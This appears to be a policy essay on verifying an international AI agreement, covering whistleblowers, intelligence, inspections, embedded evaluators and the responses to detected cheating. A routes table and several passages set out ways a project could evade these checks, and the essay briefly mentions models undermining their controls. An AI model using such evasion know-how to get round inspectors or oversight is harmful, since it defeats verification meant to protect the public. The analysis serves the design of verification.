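The log won't record 16 chips hidden in an office, but somebody has to buy them, install them and decide what they run. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Both depend heavily on how many people know about the project, and AI is likely to reduce that number.

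### Who might notice a covert project

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about each kind of violation. The table simplifies their list and adds some outsiders.

| Who | What they might know | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Which methods the project is testing | Other teams' work, if managers keep teams apart |
| Managers and officials | The project's purpose and who ordered it | Technical details |
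| Builders, technicians and guards | Where the chips are | What the chips compute |
| Suppliers, accountants and lawyers | Unusual orders and payments | The final user, if there is a middleman |
| Scientists elsewhere | Colleagues who stop publishing or change jobs without explanation | What those colleagues are working on |
| Neighbors | Construction, noise and new power lines | Anything that fits in an ordinary office |
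| Foreign intelligence agencies | Private messages, bank transfers and what recruited insiders tell them | Projects they have no reason to suspect |

People can have useful evidence without realizing it. An engineer who believes a training run is legal might still notice that the company declared a smaller model than the one the team trained.

Some groups are small enough for inspectors to contact nearly everyone in them. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and that the few groups best at attacking hardware know each other. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring chips might need to recruit such researchers, and their colleagues could notice.

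### Rotblat's societal verification

In *Societal Verification*, the physicist and disarmament campaigner Joseph Rotblat (1993) considered how states could trust a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons. He wrote that people generally accept inspections that are 90–95% effective for other weapons. He thought nuclear disarmament needed verification much closer to certainty, because a state that hid even a few warheads could blackmail other states. A ban on research that fits on 16 chips has a similar problem, because even a small hidden stock of chips could be enough to break it.

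Rotblat proposed adding citizens to the inspection system by giving each of them a right and a legal duty to report violations to an international authority. The treaty would require each member to write this into its own law, so that telling inspectors about a secret weapons program would no longer be treason.

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop, traces the idea to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Lewis Bohn, another early advocate, wanted to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the inspectors, and to require governments to publicize that law.

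Rotblat also wanted scientists to watch their own profession. They would keep a register of experts, note who had moved or stopped publishing, and look for projects that hired more young scientists than their stated purpose required. This would be harder in AI, where companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a researcher who stops publishing often has an innocent reason. AI agents that do research also have no publication record in which a gap could be noticed.

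Rotblat cited a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies as evidence that people would report their own governments. In every country, most people favored making it a duty to report secret nuclear weapons work, and at least half said they would report it themselves. Scientists and engineers were more willing than others (84% versus 69%). But telling a pollster you would report your government is much easier than actually reporting it to a foreign inspector, and nobody has run the same poll about AI.

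Rotblat acknowledged that citizens of a dictatorship would have more to fear. He replied that a dictatorship joining the treaty would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. But he underestimated how easily the police could watch the office doors. Negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons considered a "Rotblat clause" to protect citizens who report violations, but didn't agree on it.

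### What Mordechai Vanunu revealed

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona until 1985. Before leaving, he secretly took about 60 photographs inside it, and the next year he gave them to *The Sunday Times* in London. He described a six-level underground plant that separated plutonium for bombs. American scientists had visited Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s without finding the plant.

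The newspaper had nuclear experts question Vanunu and study his photographs before it published the story in October 1986. The experts concluded that Israel might have made 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought. Without the photographs he might have persuaded nobody. A rival paper had already run a story suggesting that he was a fraud.

Vanunu was a prisoner by the time his account appeared. An Israeli agent had persuaded him to fly from London to Rome, where others drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of those years in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners.

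Mordechai Vanunu's disclosure greatly improved the world's knowledge of Israel's nuclear weapons, but it didn't lead to inspections or disarmament. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had no treaty violation to report and no inspectorate to protect him. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could give a whistleblower's report legal consequences, but a state could still punish the whistleblower.

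### The chance that someone talks

A simple model shows how secrecy depends on the number of people involved. Suppose N people know a secret and each has a probability p of revealing it in any year. All of them stay silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^(N × t), so the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a slightly different version of this model to estimate p from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance program, the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. His estimates of p range from 4.09 × 10^-6 to 2.45 × 10^-4, or from about one person in 240,000 each year to one in 4,000.

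These numbers are very uncertain. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and that nobody can count the ones that didn't. This pushes his estimate of p up. Grimes also counted everyone in the institution, including all 30,000 National Security Agency employees, as if they all knew the secret, which pushes the estimate down. If only 300 of them knew about PRISM, the estimate for that case should be 100 times higher.

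Hagen also objects that colleagues who found out, rather than conspirators, exposed these scandals. This matters less here, because an AI inspectorate would welcome reports from either. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out an error in the equations for groups whose size changes over time. Grimes (2016) fixed it in *Correction*, but the estimates of p still rest on three cases.

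The model treats everyone as equally likely to talk, although a government would choose people it trusted and watch them. It also leaves out discovery by outsiders. It is therefore most useful for comparing projects of different sizes.

| Project | Chance of exposure at Grimes's lowest p | At his highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people for 5 years | 10% | 99.8% |
| 300 people for 3 years | 0.4% | 20% |
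| 20 people for 3 years | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 20 people for 1 year | 0.008% | 0.5% |

For comparison, OpenAI credited 287 people, not counting Microsoft staff, with contributing to GPT-4. Even at Grimes's highest p, a secret project of about that size would probably stay secret for three years. At that p, the 14 South Korean scientists who enriched uranium with lasers would have had a 4% chance of exposure over 11 years.

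### Fewer people, less time

If AI agents replaced 280 of the 300 people and cut the work from three years to one, the chance of exposure at the highest p would fall from 20% to 0.5% (bottom rows of the table). Each remaining person would have to be 45 times as likely to talk to bring it back to 20%. Rewards and legal protection may raise p, but probably not by that much.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay posted on a forum, argues that AI workers would also make secrecy easier, because a company can record everything they do, erase their memories and keep them from leaving. The company can also use AI to monitor its remaining human employees. The essay still calls a secret burst of AI progress somewhat unlikely, partly because large data centers are hard to hide and foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out.

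Baker and colleagues note that even a highly automated project may still involve leaders, overseers and data-center workers. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI models that do engineering to refuse and report prohibited work. A covert project could remove that training, but whoever removed it could report the project. This is a modest safeguard, because the removal might take only one or two trusted people, and a model running offline could not send a report to anyone outside the project.

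A whistleblower also has to persuade others. The essay warns that the public might dismiss a claim about a dramatic advance as more AI hype. One commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's research output, activity logs or a large set of internal messages. An inspectorate could act on less evidence: if an employee gave it a date and a data center, it could demand the records behind that day's hashes.

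### How a reporting program could work

Encrypted messages aren't enough to protect someone whose phone or office the government may be monitoring. Baker and colleagues propose face-to-face meetings in a building that the inspecting party guards. The host party would have to send relevant employees there regularly, and every visit would last the same length of time, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. Sending everyone would be impractical at a company like the chipmaker TSMC, with around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to choose who attends.

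During a visit, the employee could privately check the employer's declarations against their own knowledge. Representatives of both parties would be in the room, but neither could see the employee's screen. The parties would agree beforehand on what an employee may disclose. The employee could describe a violation and say where to look, but couldn't hand over model weights or code. If inspectors pressed for trade secrets, the employee could tell the host party.

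The host might leave people out or send impostors. Inspectors could check visitors against publications and social media, and test whether they understood their claimed jobs. But the system works mainly for declared organizations. A state wouldn't send the staff of a secret laboratory to meet inspectors, so they would need a way to make contact on their own, perhaps while traveling.

#### Rewards and hoaxes

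The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects with their help. Scher notes that it has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The program would be difficult to copy for an international agreement, because a government that breaks the agreement may never pay a penalty. Szilard suggested in 1961 that the accused government pay the informant $1 million, roughly $11 million today, and get it back if the information was wrong. A guilty government would have reason to refuse, so the members of the agreement would do better to pay into a fund in advance.

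Rotblat worried that money would encourage false reports, and preferred to rely on conscience. Baker and colleagues would pay whistleblowers only after inspectors had independently confirmed their claims. That should discourage false reports, but a whistleblower who had fled the country might have to wait years for the money. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, is campaigning against long delays in the SEC's whistleblower program.

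A cheating government could also flood inspectors with false reports to discredit the system. Rotblat proposed ignoring anonymous reports and punishing deliberate lies. But ignoring anonymous reports would silence many of the people with the most to lose. The SEC has a better compromise, which is to let people report anonymously through a lawyer but require them to reveal their identity to the agency before it pays them.

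#### Safety for the whistleblower

Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If the offer excluded families, a government could hold relatives hostage. But asylum helps only people who can leave the country, and Vanunu's kidnapping shows that they may need protection abroad too. A 1958 plan by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, which Rotblat quotes, would also have forbidden states from directly or indirectly penalizing anyone for reporting. To enforce such a rule, inspectors could ask to meet past visitors again and treat an unexplained disappearance as a violation.

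National leaders could also tell their own officials to report violations, even ones a superior had ordered. Scher cites a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. A leader running a covert project could issue the same order insincerely, but doing so would give every employee a reason to disobey orders to keep the project secret.

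Scher also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit researchers or rent chips for a secret project. These might catch careless violators, and they would make real recruiters less sure whom to trust. They would be unlikely to catch a state that uses its own long-serving officials.

### Whistleblower law in the US, EU and China

The United States has no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law offered little help. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees then published an open letter complaining that ordinary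 whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. An agreement would partly solve this by making restricted research a crime.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has sponsors from both parties. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, it would protect workers who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and would give those who suffered retaliation their jobs back with double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, and the National Whistleblower Center was campaigning for it in October. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

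California's AI safety law has protected whistleblowers since January 2026, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law's main protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer without those duties who came across a secret project might not qualify. In September, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report dangerous or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

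The EU's protections are broader. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees as well as current ones. If a company dismisses someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. Since August 2026 the directive has covered violations of the AI Act. But the directive leaves classified information to national law, and the AI Act exempts military systems and research before release. Much of what an agreement would restrict could therefore fall outside the directive.

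China has no whistleblower law specific to AI. In 2019 its government called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations, and its 2023 rules on generative AI let users report illegal services to the authorities. Reports made through these channels go to the Chinese state. China also pays citizens who report suspected spies, and a 2023 revision of its counter-espionage law widened the range of documents and data it covers.

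None of these laws would reliably protect someone who told a foreign inspectorate about a government's secret project. A Chinese engineer could face prosecution for spying, and so could an American who disclosed classified work. Rotblat's clause would therefore have to override each country's secrecy laws, at least for people reporting violations of the agreement. That may be harder to negotiate than access to data centers.

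### What intelligence agencies add

Intelligence agencies can investigate without the host party's cooperation. Scher suggests that they intercept communications, recruit human sources and search financial records for chip rentals and unusual hiring. These methods don't depend on identifying the building in satellite images. For example, a payment to a chip dealer might lead investigators to a company, and an intercepted message might reveal who worked there.

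Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 protected some intelligence gathering by forbidding each party to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites. An AI agreement could do the same, but states would still arrest human spies.

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI fills electronic channels with convincing fakes. If a government generated ten false phone calls for every real one, someone inside it could tell an agency which were real. A human source might also reach information on machines with no outside connection.

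Mulligan, a former CIA officer, thinks many AI researchers have mixed feelings about their work. Some might not care which country wins an AI race but would help a government they trusted to handle AI safely. An agreement could make them more willing to become sources, because they would be helping to enforce a promise their own government had made.

AI also makes spying harder. Cameras and software can pick out an intelligence officer's meetings from months of recorded movements, and a dishonest source can use a language model to invent reports. Mulligan acknowledges that intelligence from human sources becomes less valuable overall as fewer people have access to secrets. A covert project run mostly by AI agents would have few people for spies to recruit.

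Better lie detection might help with the people who remain. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in practice. Even at 98% accuracy, screening 5,000 researchers for 20 members of a covert project would flag about 100 innocent people. A polygraph that wrongly flags one in ten innocent people would flag about 500.

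Scher suggests funding research to improve such tools. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them. Their caution seems right for an agreement that relies on whistleblowers, because a covert project could use the same tools to identify staff who had talked.

### Turning secrets into evidence

An agency that learns of a violation may be unable to prove it without endangering its source. If the agency published a fact that only 12 people knew, the host party would know to look for the leak among them. If automation cut that number to three, the agency would have to withhold even more.

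Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, German intelligence wouldn't let American officers question Curveball, a defector who had made up a story about mobile germ laboratories, but the Americans used his claims anyway.

Agencies also find violations mostly in rival countries, because that is usually where they look. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* describes a similar "selective gaze" among independent analysts of satellite images, who work mostly in the United States and Western Europe and concentrate on countries their governments already distrust. An inspectorate that relied on American tips would hear a lot about China but little about a covert American project.

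Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China, and on China to watch the United States. But either might keep a discovery secret to protect a source or gain an advantage in other negotiations, and the countries relying on them would have no way of knowing.

Other governments may also refuse to believe what an intelligence agency tells them. In 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which were hard to explain away. In 2003 it played recordings of intercepted Iraqi conversations to the council and failed to convince France, Germany or Russia. A photograph of an office proves very little, so evidence of a small AI project would probably be more like the recordings.

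Inspectors could use a tip from a secret source only to decide where to look, so that nobody would have to trust the source. If the tip concerned declared chips, the host party would already have committed to a record of their work on the day in question, and inspectors could demand the data behind it. This check would do little harm if the tip were false, and could produce evidence that every member could examine if it were true. If the tip concerned an undeclared office, inspectors would have to get inside before anyone moved the chips.

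## Which inspections and audits catch which routes

A right to enter any office within hours would help catch a small hidden cluster, but not a mislabeled experiment or a copied file. The table matches each route with the check that seems most likely to catch it. Entries marked (E) rest on evidence from a test, published data or a past case, and the others are judgments.

| Route | Scale needed | Main trace | Best check | What defeats that check | Likely time to detection |
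|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt or undefined work | Any | A declared site, or a dispute over wording | Chip declarations and a list of approved training methods | The agreement's own text (E) | Immediate, but inspectors find no violation |
| Mislabeled job | One job | The code and data behind the hashes | AI review of code against a registered plan | Work with both permitted and prohibited uses | Weeks to months |
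| Split project | Dozens of small jobs | Links between jobs (E) | Search of a full index of jobs | Pieces that share no code, data or users | Days to months |
| Rigged chip or tap | One pod, about 200 chips | Hashes or re-runs that don't match | Several taps from separate suppliers | A flaw that all the taps share | Days, or decades if the suppliers are in on it (E) |
| Hidden data center | 10,000 chips or more | Missing chips and a 10-megawatt load (E) | Sales records, satellite images and a visit | Chips set aside before the agreement | 1 to 10 years (E) |
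| Small hidden cluster | 16 to 1,000 chips | The people involved | Whistleblowers and intelligence | A small, loyal staff | 4 years or more, or never (E) |
| Copied model weights | One disk and 16 chips | A large outgoing transfer | Upload limits and searches at exits | Copies made before the agreement | Hours, or never |
| Unlogged researchers | A few people and up to 16 chips (E) | A new method with no history | Review of large training runs | Keeping the method off declared chips | When the method reaches a declared run |
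| Foreign contractor or cloud | Hundreds of rented chips | Payments and contracts | Customer checks by cloud companies | Hidden owners, or a state outside the agreement (E) | 2 years to over a decade (E) |

The times in the last column are the least certain entries, including the marked ones. They come from secret weapons programs, Crypto AG and German rearmament, because no government has yet been bound by an AI agreement. They also leave out undiscovered programs.

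A large covert project would probably need several routes, and each one adds a way of getting caught. Suppose a project needs hidden chips, copied weights and recruited experts, and each carries an independent 30% chance of exposing it. The project then has a 66% chance of being exposed, or 51% if the copied model can replace the experts.

Many of the checks in the table aren't ready. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years, while Harack and colleagues allow five years for data-center rules. The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so even a complete version might not find a team using 16 chips.

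### Routine visits and resident inspectors

On a routine visit to a declared site, inspectors count chips, examine the taps and compare what they see with the host party's records. If the host party knows the date, it can stop any prohibited work beforehand. Random dates help, but only if visits are frequent. If someone rewires a pod for 30 days to keep its work out of the log, two random visits a year give a 16% chance that at least one falls within that period, and 12 visits give a 64% chance.

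Resident inspectors stay at a site full time, and rival states have accepted them before. For 13 years from 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They watched the gates and could check any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors at an AI data center could guard the exits the same way, though they would be looking for something as small as a memory card.

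Inspectors can miss a serious problem even when they work on site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up for years while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors worked at the plant. An auditor of AI research could likewise be on site every day and miss a mislabeled project.

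A cheaper alternative is to require companies to keep records and give inspectors any they request. Scher expects companies to accept this more readily than a resident auditor, but considers it weaker evidence of compliance. Neither measure gives inspectors the right to enter an undeclared building.

### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can block an abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. After they arrive, it has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Well before that deadline, it must start recording the vehicles that leave.

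An office could easily be emptied in four and a half days, though that may not be long enough to clean up a chemical plant. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers of about 130 kilograms each, which a few people could load into a van within an hour. A site with 10,000 H100s would have 1,250 such servers, weighing over 160 tonnes, plus cooling equipment and power lines that would be hard to remove unnoticed. An AI agreement would therefore need to give inspectors much faster access to small sites than to large ones.

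No member has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997, and the usual explanations are political. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accused state can respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser. A government acting on secret intelligence may have to reveal some of it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim they cleared it.

Members also have milder options. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury but asked the treaty's inspectors only to identify the poison, not to search a Russian laboratory. The longer members go without requesting a search, the more hostile the first request will probably look.

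New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty, gave each country a yearly quota of visits to declared sites, so a visit implied no accusation. The two countries carried out more than 300 visits. An AI agreement could give each party 20 short-notice visits a year to any address and require it to use them all. Inspectors would find an ordinary office on most visits, and those visits would help disguise the few that followed a secret tip.

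Searching an ordinary office affects its owners' rights, so someone independent should approve each search. Scher suggests an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. This would protect against searches without specific grounds, but the judge would have to decide within hours and keep the address secret from the host government.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest current practice to resident inspection is voluntary. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access to internal systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

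Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help criminals. It says evaluators can instead examine that information and publish their conclusions, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

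Anthropic can require some redactions but can't stop METR from publishing. METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR had worse terms when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, though it didn't redact any of it.

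METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, about 12 inspectors could study 20 companies once a year, so staffing would be a smaller obstacle than access.

OpenAI started a similar pilot in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four groups work on site in a secure environment under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing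 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but also thinks the pilot falls short of the promise. For example, METR's first assessment covers a single training run, though METR can set its own priorities within it.

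Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's account of the publishing rules. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so.

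A treaty inspectorate couldn't accept that rule, because its best lead might be a remark that the company would never confirm. It would also need powers that none of these evaluators have. Anthropic and OpenAI chose whom to admit and can decline to renew the arrangement. The evaluators assess the models' risks, but they don't audit every chip, look for undeclared sites or report to a rival government.

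These arrangements also cover only part of what verification would require. United Nations (2025) lists four ways to verify what AI developers do: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to its own activity, and protection for whistleblowers. It notes that audits require some trust, and that rival states would trust each other much less than METR and Anthropic do.

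Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to audit yet. Researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardized claims about it that an outsider could test. A treaty inspector could more easily check numerical rules, such as the 16-chip limit, but would have much the same difficulty deciding whether a project counts as restricted research.

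An agreement should copy at least the OpenAI term that lets Apollo explain publicly what limited its work. If every inspection report listed the rooms, records and people that the host party had kept from inspectors, other governments could judge how far to trust a clean result.

### How much several checks add

Three checks that each detect half of all violations together catch 87.5% if they are independent, but only 50% if they always fail together.

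Most combinations will be somewhere in between. Suppose that in a fraction s of cases the checks all succeed or all fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. If there are k checks and each detects a fraction d of violations, together they catch

s × d + (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − d)^k)

If three checks each detect half of cases and s is 20%, together they detect 80%. More checks with the same weakness cannot raise that above 90%. At that point, a check that fails for a different reason helps more.

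Chip sales records, power data and whistleblowers are fairly independent ways to detect a hidden data center, though a government that controls the chipmaker, the power company and the staff could still defeat all three.

Many checks also depend on permission to enter the country. Routine visits, resident auditors, guarded taps and meetings with employees could all stop the day a host party expelled the inspectors. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States had to rely mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence. An AI agreement therefore needs at least one strong check that works without the host party's cooperation.

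Combining checks also raises the false alarm rate. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, about 3% of innocent sites will set off at least one alarm. Requiring two alarms before acting would cut that to 0.03% if the checks' errors were unrelated, but inspectors would then catch only 50% of violations, the same as with a single check. A sensible compromise is to ask questions after one alarm and demand entry after two.

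### Whether detection comes in time

Even a good chance of detecting a project is little use if the project finishes first. The table uses an assumed 20% chance per year that inspectors will discover a project. Its last column counts only discoveries made at least six months before the project finishes, on the assumption that governments need that long to respond.

| Length of project | Chance of discovery | Chance of discovery with six months left |
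|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 89% | 88% |
| 5 years | 67% | 63% |
| 2 years | 36% | 28% |
| 1 year | 20% | 11% |
| 6 months | 11% | None |

Automation would probably make both inputs worse, because it shortens the project and leaves fewer people who might expose it.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, mainly because it would be short of chips. In Plan A, declared projects use about 100 million H100-equivalents for AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has.

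How much this slows the project depends on how closely research speed follows computing power. If the two are proportional, a covert project would need 200 years to match one year of declared progress. If speed rises with the square root of computing power, the project would need 14 years, and if it rises with the cube root, less than six. These figures are simple illustrations rather than the forecasters' own model. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far computing power limits frontier AI research.

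The forecast also depends on the deal starting early. Plan A begins about a year before AI can take over coding at the leading developers. The forecasters would worry much more about covert projects if a deal began after that point, because a cheater could then copy a model that already did much of the research. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic already do a growing share of this work, so there may be little time left for an early start.

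One reader of Plan A argued that a large hidden stock of chips could be dangerous much sooner. If running the equivalent of a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million such brains. That many fast artificial researchers might rediscover whatever methods the agreement had banned. The argument depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a brain performs, and it assumes that the project already has software as efficient as a brain.

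Another reader thought that even a very capable hidden AI would have to build robots, factories or drones before it could overpower other countries, and that outsiders would notice. This would give inspectors another chance to find the project, unless it gained its advantage by breaking into computers. But by the time factories appeared, stopping the project might take a war.

A project that did need a decade would have to replace its whole stock of chips in secret if most AI chips wear out after about five years, as the second reader believed. But the project might outlast the agreement. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties lasted a few decades but have now expired, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

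### What has to happen after detection

To deter a cheater, the penalty has to be more than five times the expected gain if the chance of detection is 20%, and about one and a half times the gain if the chance is 67%. Both figures assume that other governments will impose the penalty.

Responses to detected treaty violations have often been slow. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk whose location broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the Soviet Union didn't admit the violation until 1989. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. By 2019 Russia had deployed the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty that year. A covert AI project could finish in a fraction of those five years.

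Inspectors with full access can also find problems and fail to get them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, who had identified many of its problems but hadn't forced it to fix them in time.

An AI agreement should therefore specify the response in advance. If there is strong evidence of a hidden cluster, the agreement could automatically require the host party to switch off the site within a day, leave the chips and disks in place, and make the staff available for interviews. Refusing would count as a violation, so the host party couldn't gain time by arguing about the evidence. The accused state also shouldn't vote on the finding, though the draft agreement might allow the United States and China to do so.

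The penalty should take effect quickly as well. Stopping sales of new chips would hurt a country that depends on imports, but perhaps not for a year or two. Making the host party switch off a tenth of its declared chips would hurt immediately, and inspectors could check that it had complied. Neither penalty would deter a government that expected its covert project to settle the rivalry for good, so the other parties would have to stop that project before it finished.

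They would also have to take away what the project had gained. Even if researchers remember a new training method, inspectors can keep it off declared chips by refusing to add it to the approved list.

If none of this worked, the other parties could resume their own AI development. In Plan A they would have the chips to do it, so one of its supporters thinks a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage. The same project might be decisive if the world had dismantled its chip industry. But a critic of Plan A worries that keeping so many chips ready would make any collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Resuming development would also restart the race the parties had wanted to avoid, so a cheater might doubt that they would do it.

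Penalties should be much lower for a government that reports its own violation. South Korea admitted its scientists' secret experiments, and the IAEA's board didn't refer the case to the Security Council. If governments were punished as heavily for confessing as for getting caught, an official who discovered a forbidden project in a national laboratory would have good reason to keep quiet.
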